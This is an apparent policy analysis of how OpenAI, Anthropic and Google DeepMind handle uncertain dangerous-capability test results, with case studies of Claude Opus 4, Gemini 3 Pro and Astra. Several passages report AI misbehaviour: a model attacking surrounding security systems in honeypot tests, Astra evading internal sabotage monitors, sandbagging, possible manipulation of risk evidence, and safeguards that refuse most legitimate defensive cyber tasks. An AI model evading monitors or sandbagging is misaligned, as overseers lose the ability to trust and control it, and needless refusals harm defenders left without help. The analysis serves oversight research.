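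| Thresholds | Mentioned: may need "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" | Rule: starts on safeguards "even if a formal capability determination has not yet been made" | Rule: will "incorporate appropriate safety margins" | Rule: sets early alerts, and may move them if "our safety buffer is no longer adequate" |
| Sampling error | Unmentioned; closest phrase: "potential methodological weaknesses" | Unmentioned; closest phrase: "observations that should affect interpretation of the results" | Unmentioned; closest phrase: "methodological robustness of evaluation results" | Unmentioned; closest phrase: "any robustness tests" |

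Eleven of the 20 entries are rules, five are mentions and four are blanks. No company gives a number. Some of the grades are close calls. OpenAI reviews its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once every 12 months and takes account of incidents in the industry, which a lenient reader might accept as a rule about threat models. Google DeepMind admits that its risk assessments in general are subjective, but a strict reader might conclude that it never mentions the weakness of proxy tasks. Changing either grade would not affect the bottom row, and there would still be no numbers.

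OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's announced plans do not include a new way of treating doubtful test results, so the current grades may carry over into the new version. The existing version also shows that a stated expectation does little to bind a company. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but in September 2026 it placed Astra at that level under the unrevised thresholds.

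### Margins without a size

The labs' frameworks cover elicitation in the most detail, especially OpenAI's. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for testers to match the access that attackers would have, for instance by training the model further if the company plans to publish the model's weights. OpenAI also promises to follow new elicitation techniques and to reassess its tests as needed.

But a company that wants to clear a model needs more than a lower bound. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from April 2025, argues that the whole point of these tests is to find an upper bound. A developer can estimate one by adding a buffer:

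estimated upper bound = test score + allowance for better elicitation and better tests

The reviewer objects that OpenAI never mentions such a buffer. In the invented example, where the model scored 55 percent and the threshold was 60, a five-point buffer would have changed the verdict. OpenAI writes, "We incorporate this uncertainty into our assessments", but doesn't say how. It may deliberately set its indicative thresholds low to leave room for stronger attackers, but readers can't tell because OpenAI doesn't explain in the framework how it chooses them.

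A year later, OpenAI included safety margins in its other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but gave neither their size nor their unit. The framework is vague about numbers in general. OpenAI writes that its three cyber tiers seek "to quantify model capabilities" and calls them "measurable thresholds", but describes them only in words. It also says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but does not include the estimates.

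Google DeepMind's buffer is mainly a margin of time, so the right size depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the threshold. An adjustable buffer makes more sense than a fixed number of points.

Google DeepMind may move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. A threshold that triggers much too early does need to be moved, but the framework gives no values for the alert thresholds, so an outsider could not tell a justified change from an excuse. The framework describes alert thresholds only for the critical levels, not for the lower, tracked ones.

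### Low scores get less scrutiny

The rules on proxy tasks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* protect better against false alarms than against missed dangerous capabilities. Automated tests come first, and a high score tends to lead to slower studies that OpenAI calls "deep dives", which check the findings through, for example, work by human experts or laboratory trials. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can still ask for a deep dive in that case, but is not required to.

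This is a problem because proxy tasks can understate what a model can do as well as exaggerate it. Cyber tests with assigned targets, for example, may understate it. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI applies its holistic judgement both to findings that a model has reached a threshold and to findings that it has not, but it does not require an expert study of every model that scores low.

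Google DeepMind has an even earlier filter. It runs a full assessment before it first releases a new model to outsiders. For later versions, it starts with general signs of change, such as the model's size, origin and results on ordinary benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if a version has meaningfully improved and the improvement could undermine the company's case that the risks are acceptable. It may run light versions of the dangerous capability tests when deciding whether to repeat it. The general signs are a proxy for those tests, so they might miss a version that has gained one dangerous skill without improving much overall.

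According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI leaves open whether its High threshold for biology means enabling 0.01 percent of novices to create a weapon or all of them. A trial with 153 participants would be far too small to rule out the danger if the threshold is 0.01 percent, but a handful of participants failing would be enough if it is all novices. Until OpenAI chooses between these readings, nobody can check a proxy against the threshold, so OpenAI's rule that tests must closely track the harm doesn't help much.

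### Threats nobody has listed

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a category for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI later dropped it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the change, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. That seems right for testing, because nobody can write test tasks for a danger nobody has thought of. A company could still allow for such a danger in its decisions, for example by releasing each new model to a small group first, even when every test is reassuring. None of the four documents has such a rule.

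The companies have ways of adding to the list of known threats. Google DeepMind reviews its risk domains at least once a year and tries to learn from incidents after release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of the research categories and considers whether the evidence justifies a change. Anthropic has to publish the criteria it used to choose its threats. This rule may be the most useful to outsiders, because knowing why a company left out a danger lets them argue with the reason.

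### Arguments and reviewers instead of rules

The table lists one rule for Anthropic and four for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, partly because Anthropic leaves most of the detail to its Risk Reports, which must set out the evidence about each model and the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk already posed by competitors' models.

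Outside reviewers could provide a stronger check. Anthropic requires them to have significant experience with tests of dangerous capabilities, and considers it especially important that they know how such tests can mislead. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They receive a version of the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the strength of the analysis and on whether the redactions hide anything that matters. These provisions for outside review are the closest the policy comes to a rule about elicitation or proxy tasks.

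Anthropic must hold such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions themselves. Anthropic found in November 2026 that it had met that threshold, so these reviews may become compulsory more often. In a separate check about once a year, a third party assesses whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

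Anthropic acknowledges that an AI could manipulate the evidence used in a risk assessment, but only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI systems can automate research, they may also do much of the analysis behind these assessments, so Anthropic says developers should then consider the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect." It recommends very high standards of evidence at that point, but nobody has yet committed to following them.

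### What the published results add

A company may do more in practice than its policy requires. Anthropic's policy sets no standard for elicitation, but its staff checked for sandbagging in tests of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's frameworks do not mention sampling error, but the system card for GPT-5.6 gives chance as a possible reason for some scores.

Readers may still have to work out the size of an uncertainty themselves. OpenAI's test of laboratory knowledge has a threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 90 percent under generous scoring, with a 95 percent Wilson interval from just under 80 to about 95 percent, so the threshold is just inside the interval's lower end. Its unadjusted score was 63 percent, with an interval from 51 to 74 percent, entirely below the threshold. The choice of scoring method therefore moved the result more than chance was likely to. OpenAI published both scores, which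 makes this comparison possible.

Companies can also add to their findings after a release. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) amended Astra's system card to include results from updated alignment evaluations. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI describes them as built on existing capabilities. But an always-on agent has more time and chances to act than one that answers a single request, so testers may need to revisit the threat model and the elicitation budget. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for new testing if the ways people can use a model change significantly and the existing reports no longer apply.

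Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. Google DeepMind promises less in the disclosure section of its framework. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk that safeguards have not dealt with, the company aims to share relevant information with governments. This information may include the design of its evaluations, the results and any robustness tests. The company may also inform other organisations.

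A lab can stop a good practice without notice if no policy requires it, though a written promise doesn't guarantee that the lab will follow through. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of a model that staff had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ignored that promise.

### Other companies and outside scores

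METR compared the policies of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Microsoft's 2025 framework has a clear rule on elicitation, under which testers should account for the resources of the attackers in the threat model. Meta's framework has testers give the model tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker might use. Amazon aims to find the outer limits of a model's dangerous abilities. Microsoft and Meta would count as having a rule on elicitation, and Amazon as at least mentioning it.

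xAI was unusual in giving numbers in its 2025 framework. For example, it wanted its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. But this figure limits how often the safeguards may fail. It does not show how much the model could do without them, or how uncertain anyone is about that, so it would not earn the grade "number" for any of the five doubts.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The 65 criteria were based on risk management in safety-critical industries and covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost all the companies lacked a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate and a systematic way of searching for unknown risks.

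These scores apply to the 2025 editions, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced. They also depend on a judgment about what a framework should contain. A reader who doubts that anyone can yet give a defensible figure for catastrophic risk would deduct fewer marks for a missing risk limit. Still, it is hard to blame the low scores on the immaturity of the science, because SaferAI found that a company could reach 52 percent just by adopting the best practices already present among the twelve frameworks.

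Companies borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its five criteria for tracking a risk, and that its capability reports parallel Anthropic's. If one company published a numerical elicitation margin, others would have an example to follow and less reason to claim that it could not be done.

### What companies have to disclose

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they define their thresholds and assess whether a model has reached them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law leaves the methods to the developer, so a company could probably comply without revealing how hard it had tried to draw out a model's abilities or how wide the interval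 around a score was.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to elicit capabilities at least as well as the attackers in their risk scenarios could. Their evaluations must be reproducible, internally valid and informative about behaviour outside the test. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for the limits of the assessment, which the code says can include weak elicitation. This requirement probably explains why OpenAI includes safety margins in the document it wrote for regulators but not in the *Preparedness Framework*.

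The code does not specify how large the margin must be, and it allows risk estimates in words as well as numbers. It also does not apply to every company in the same way, because Meta declined to sign it.

Regulators may see more than the public does. OpenAI calls the *Frontier Governance Framework* a "publicly available summary" of its safety and security framework under the code, so the full document may contain numbers that the summary lacks. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

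STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, contains the most explicit request for error bars, but it is voluntary and covers only chemical and biological tests. A company can therefore meet its legal duties in California, follow its own framework exactly and still publish a score without indicating how much it could vary by chance.

Legal duties may discourage precision. SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. If a company promised a margin of ten points and applied eight, the violation would be easy to prove. It would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only an "appropriate" margin.

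### Is loose wording better?

The companies have better reasons than legal caution for not specifying their tests in advance. Anthropic's first policy relied on prespecified tests, but by October 2024 the company had concluded that such tests can miss emerging risks or be stricter than the real danger warrants. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one beforehand.

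Anthropic found that a fixed schedule could also do harm. Testing every three months made the measurements worse because teams had to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough ones and better methods, so the company lengthened the interval to six months.

Test results since 2024 support the case against permanent evaluation rules. A company that had permanently tied its decisions to a score on written virology questions that year would now depend on a test on which models outscore the experts. Google DeepMind describes its framework as based on "early and evolving research" and expects it to change substantially. OpenAI presents its list of possible safeguards as examples rather than a checklist.

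Critics object more to the lack of a standard for how much assurance is enough than to the lack of named tests. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this requirement would be right at any level of danger, so it doesn't specify how much assurance OpenAI wants at this level. The phrase "appropriate safety margins" has the same weakness. Wording this open leaves the company's leaders to decide what it means case by case, and the reviewer doubts that OpenAI's advisory group or board could successfully object.

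The developers' argument is stronger for the choice of tests than for reporting. The best test may change every few months, but every test has a number of tasks, a computing budget and an interval around its score. A company could promise to publish these for whatever test it uses, along with its own estimate of how much a better-equipped attacker might add, and the promise would still apply when the test changed. This would not settle the disputes over thresholds and unlisted threats, but it would let outsiders see when a result had been close.

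A specific promise is useful even when a company breaks it. In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluation results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI ignored this commitment. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available. The reviewer calls the new wording "weaker but more honest". It is also much harder to break, so later critics may have nothing definite to hold against the company.

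## What have labs done when they could not tell whether a threshold was crossed?

Because the frameworks do not quantify uncertainty, company leaders have decided uncertain cases one at a time. They can add safeguards unless they have ruled out that a model crossed the threshold, or add them only once they have shown that it did.

A company may add safeguards unless it can rule out danger, or add them only once it has proof of danger. These two standards lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear. If the interval around a score includes the threshold, the company adds safeguards under the first standard but not under the second. Worse tests widen the interval, so they lead to more safeguards under the first standard and fewer under the second.

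### Two early cases in biology

Anthropic followed the first standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with protections it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). At the time, its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 percent on average with Opus 4's help and 25 percent with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not established that the model was over the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out the way it had for every earlier model. The deciding doubt was about the proxy task, since a better plan on paper may not bring anyone much closer to a weapon.

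Anthropic had prepared for this in October 2024 by publishing plans for four layers of protection: access controls, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to jailbreaks. It still distinguished between models, releasing Opus 4 with ASL-3 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without it on the same day.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the threats the standard covered were highly sophisticated, state-controlled ones. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described the change as minor, but it made the standard easier to meet shortly before it applied to the company.

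OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its High threshold. It treated the system as High anyway, as a precaution, and activated the safeguards for that level. Again, the uncertainty was about how well the tests reflected the real activity. OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching this threshold and described the extra safeguards, testing and security it was preparing.

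### Gemini sets off an alert

Google DeepMind has a category between "reached" and "not reached" for such cases. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), if the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it puts the model in this category and applies safeguards on that basis. The judgement includes a safety margin to allow for the limits of the company's threat models and tests.

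Gemini 3 Pro did not receive this label for cyberattack, although it reached the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's benchmark but solved none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. A model at the critical level could help with high-impact attacks that would cause severe additional harm. To connect the challenges to that level, Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each phase had cost the attackers. It then used the challenges to estimate how much of that cost a model could save. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level but kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

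The 13 failures are good evidence that the model was not yet a reliable attacker, but the sample is small. If they count as 13 independent trials, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its success rate runs from zero to about 23 percent. At a rate near 23 percent, an attacker who can try many targets could do a lot of damage. The verdict therefore depends mostly on the cost estimates, which came from only a few experts for each attack.

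In biology, Google did use the middle verdict for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, because it could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Later analysis satisfied Google that the model had not. Google then revised its framework to assess expected real-world harm rather than capability alone. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro set off no biology alert, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of biology benchmarks and about the same on virology troubleshooting. Google considers the new threshold better calibrated, and it kept the biology safeguards. Still, a model at least as capable on these tests received a more reassuring verdict because the threshold had changed.

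### Anthropic rules on automated research

In February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's work, but it concluded that the model was below the threshold for automated AI research. In May 2025, a similar difficulty had been enough for it to treat Opus 4 as over a threshold.

Anthropic supplemented that conclusion with a report on the risk of sabotage, which was part of what it would have had to provide if the model had formally crossed the threshold. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Providing the report was better than only stating the conclusion, but Anthropic decided for itself which of the requirements to meet.

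In its latest ruling, in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the rewritten threshold. METR's measurements were close to the required doubling, but the company relied on what it expected from future models, so the deciding uncertainty was about the threshold. The declaration commits Anthropic mainly to plans and reports, not to a pause.

### Astra moves from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decision about Astra was harder because its 2025 framework called for a drastic response at the Critical level. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this publicly the next day.

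OpenAI had strong benchmark results, but they were hard to trust. OpenAI later described a run in which Astra received the details of a software flaw from 2023 and failed to build a working attack on it. The model then recalled a different flaw, published in 2024, and broke in through that one. Recalling old flaws would help little against a system whose flaws nobody has found yet.

Over the following weeks, OpenAI tested Astra on such systems. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, using up to 64 subagents (helper copies working in parallel). The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system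 succeeded within 12 hours.

Results from Irregular, an outside tester, were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both sets of results can be right, because the targets differed and the effort may have too. OpenAI's finding therefore depends heavily on a few successes that its own staff observed against products it has not named, which OpenAI decided on 1 September were enough.

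In early August, OpenAI doubted whether skill on benchmarks carried over to real, well-protected software. By September, it had seen that happen, and the remaining doubt was about how many systems count as "many" under the threshold. The evidence still would not have satisfied a strict demand for proof.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

For a model at the Critical level, the *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in April 2025 that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and OpenAI was still working on that response when it needed one. The table tracks OpenAI's development work, including reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives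 rewards for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded about Astra | What it did with development |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | No public finding yet | Paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Held back its largest planned run; continued smaller-scale training |
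| 28 August | No new announcement | Restarted the large run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Meets Critical | Still held back some small experimental runs |
| 3 September | Meets Critical | Released Astra with stronger protections |

OpenAI never stopped all development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, though the framework used the word "halt", not "slow". OpenAI also linked the two-week pause, the broadest of these measures, to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

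OpenAI arguably kept to the text of its framework. The framework lists the halt among its "guidelines", and the halt ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, which could happen before it has finished installing them. In August, OpenAI had also not yet found that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. The framework required additional safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach that level, and OpenAI added them.

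The defence is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI's August posts do not give a date by which it had finished specifying a Critical standard. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, while some Astra training was already running under them. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI set the standard before resuming work or set it to a level the resumed work could meet. OpenAI was also the only judge of whether the standard was high enough.

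Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

Once OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the decision to release it depended on its safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. It also built "honeypot" tests, which give a model an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of one set of tests, and Astra never did. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks that would unlock seriously harmful help and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

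But OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks when told to. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The release decision therefore had the same weakness as the capability tests, since testers may have failed to find a way around the safeguards that does exist.

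OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduces a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within limits that researchers set. OpenAI launched this specialised cyber model three months after it had been unable to rule out Critical capability.

### What a demand for proof would have changed

The table compares the five decisions with what a company would probably have done if it had waited for proof. None of the companies uses the terms in the last column, so those entries are an interpretation.

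| Decision | What the company did | If it had waited for proof | Location of the deciding doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Treated it as over the threshold | No ASL-3 protections | Proxy tasks |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | Treated it as over the threshold | No High safeguards | Proxy tasks |
| Gemini 3 Pro, cyberattack | Judged it below, but kept safeguards | Same verdict, with safeguards optional | Proxy tasks |
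| Anthropic, automated research | Declared a crossing it expected | No declaration yet | Thresholds |
| Astra, cyberattack, 7 August | Tightened security and paused some work | The same steps about three weeks later, at the earliest | Proxy tasks, then thresholds |

Sampling error did not decide any of them.

### The case for acting before there is proof

The best argument for the first standard comes from the costs. In the earlier example of the 40 hacking tasks, the cut-off for applying safeguards was their cost divided by the loss they would prevent, *C* / *L*. Suppose a company counts danger as "shown" at a probability of 90 percent. Waiting for that would make sense only if:

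*C* / *L* = 0.9, so *L* ≈ 1.1 × *C*

The company would have to believe that a catastrophe costs barely more than the safeguards against it. The example's 5 percent cut-off is much closer to what people mean by "cannot rule out."

The first standard also gives a lab a reason to test well. A lab that must rule out danger has to add safeguards when its results are vague, so it benefits from more precise tests. If it can instead wait for proof of danger, it can avoid safeguards by testing less or by leaving the hardest tests until after the release.

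Proof can also arrive too late to be useful. A company that had waited for the results of Active Site's laboratory trial could have released new models without protections in the meantime, and the results would still not have settled what it should do. A precaution is easier to correct. Google treated Deep Think as possibly having crossed the threshold in biology, then changed its verdict after further analysis, so it may have applied some safeguards that it did not need.

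These arguments are strongest where the safeguards already exist. Anthropic had spent months preparing ASL-3, and OpenAI had announced its biology preparations before ChatGPT agent. For the Critical level, OpenAI's rule called for a halt, but the company had no finished standard for ending one. Admitting that it could not rule out Critical capability therefore risked a halt with no set end. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting this within a day, but it softened the consequence.

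### When every model is a precaution

The first objection is that the exception becomes the rule. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was assuming new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025). By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest.

When a lab restricts a model without knowing whether it has crossed a threshold, the harm from doing so depends on how much legitimate work the restrictions block. In biology, they now block fairly little. In OpenAI's own test, Astra wrongly refused about 2 percent of harmless biology requests, compared with about 8 percent for GPT-5.5, though further filters add to that. SecureBio found that a version with safeguards allowed about 95 percent of harmless requests. In cybersecurity, the restrictions block much more. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed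 only 2.4 percent of a set of defensive tasks that involve building a sample attack to confirm a flaw, compared with 92 percent for vetted users in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. Defenders outside the programme lose nearly all of that help, so a company needs better grounds to restrict cyber skills by default than to restrict biology skills.

A second objection is that precaution can replace measurement. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating its newest model, Astra, as High in biology "precautionarily" and saying that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three are saturated. Without those two, Astra is above the threshold on one test and below it on the other. A company would need stronger evidence to prove High capability, but once it has accepted the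 safeguards, it has little reason to pay for better tests.

OpenAI kept measuring, however, but moved its effort to the next threshold, Critical, where a result could still change what it did. It introduced three new biology tests for that level, based on unpublished laboratory data, and Astra fell short on all of them. This is a sensible use of scarce experts if the safeguards at the lower level are adequate and impose little burden. People affected by needless restrictions may disagree, since nobody has said what result would lift them.

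The third objection, that a label covering every new model cannot help anyone choose between them, is the hardest to answer. OpenAI partly addresses it by varying the safeguards within a level. It gave Sol and Terra detectors that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of harmful output, but did not list Luna among the models that had them. The useful distinctions then come from judgements about each model rather than from the threshold.

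Moving to the next threshold only postpones the problem, and in cybersecurity the delay was short. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and the first it treated as Critical in September. Its framework has no level above Critical. If later models are at least as capable as Astra, they will all receive the same label, and there will be no higher threshold to rule out.

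In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues for a different approach, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whichever side of a threshold the model was on. This would remove the need to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but somebody would still have to decide whether the argument for continuing is good enough. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.
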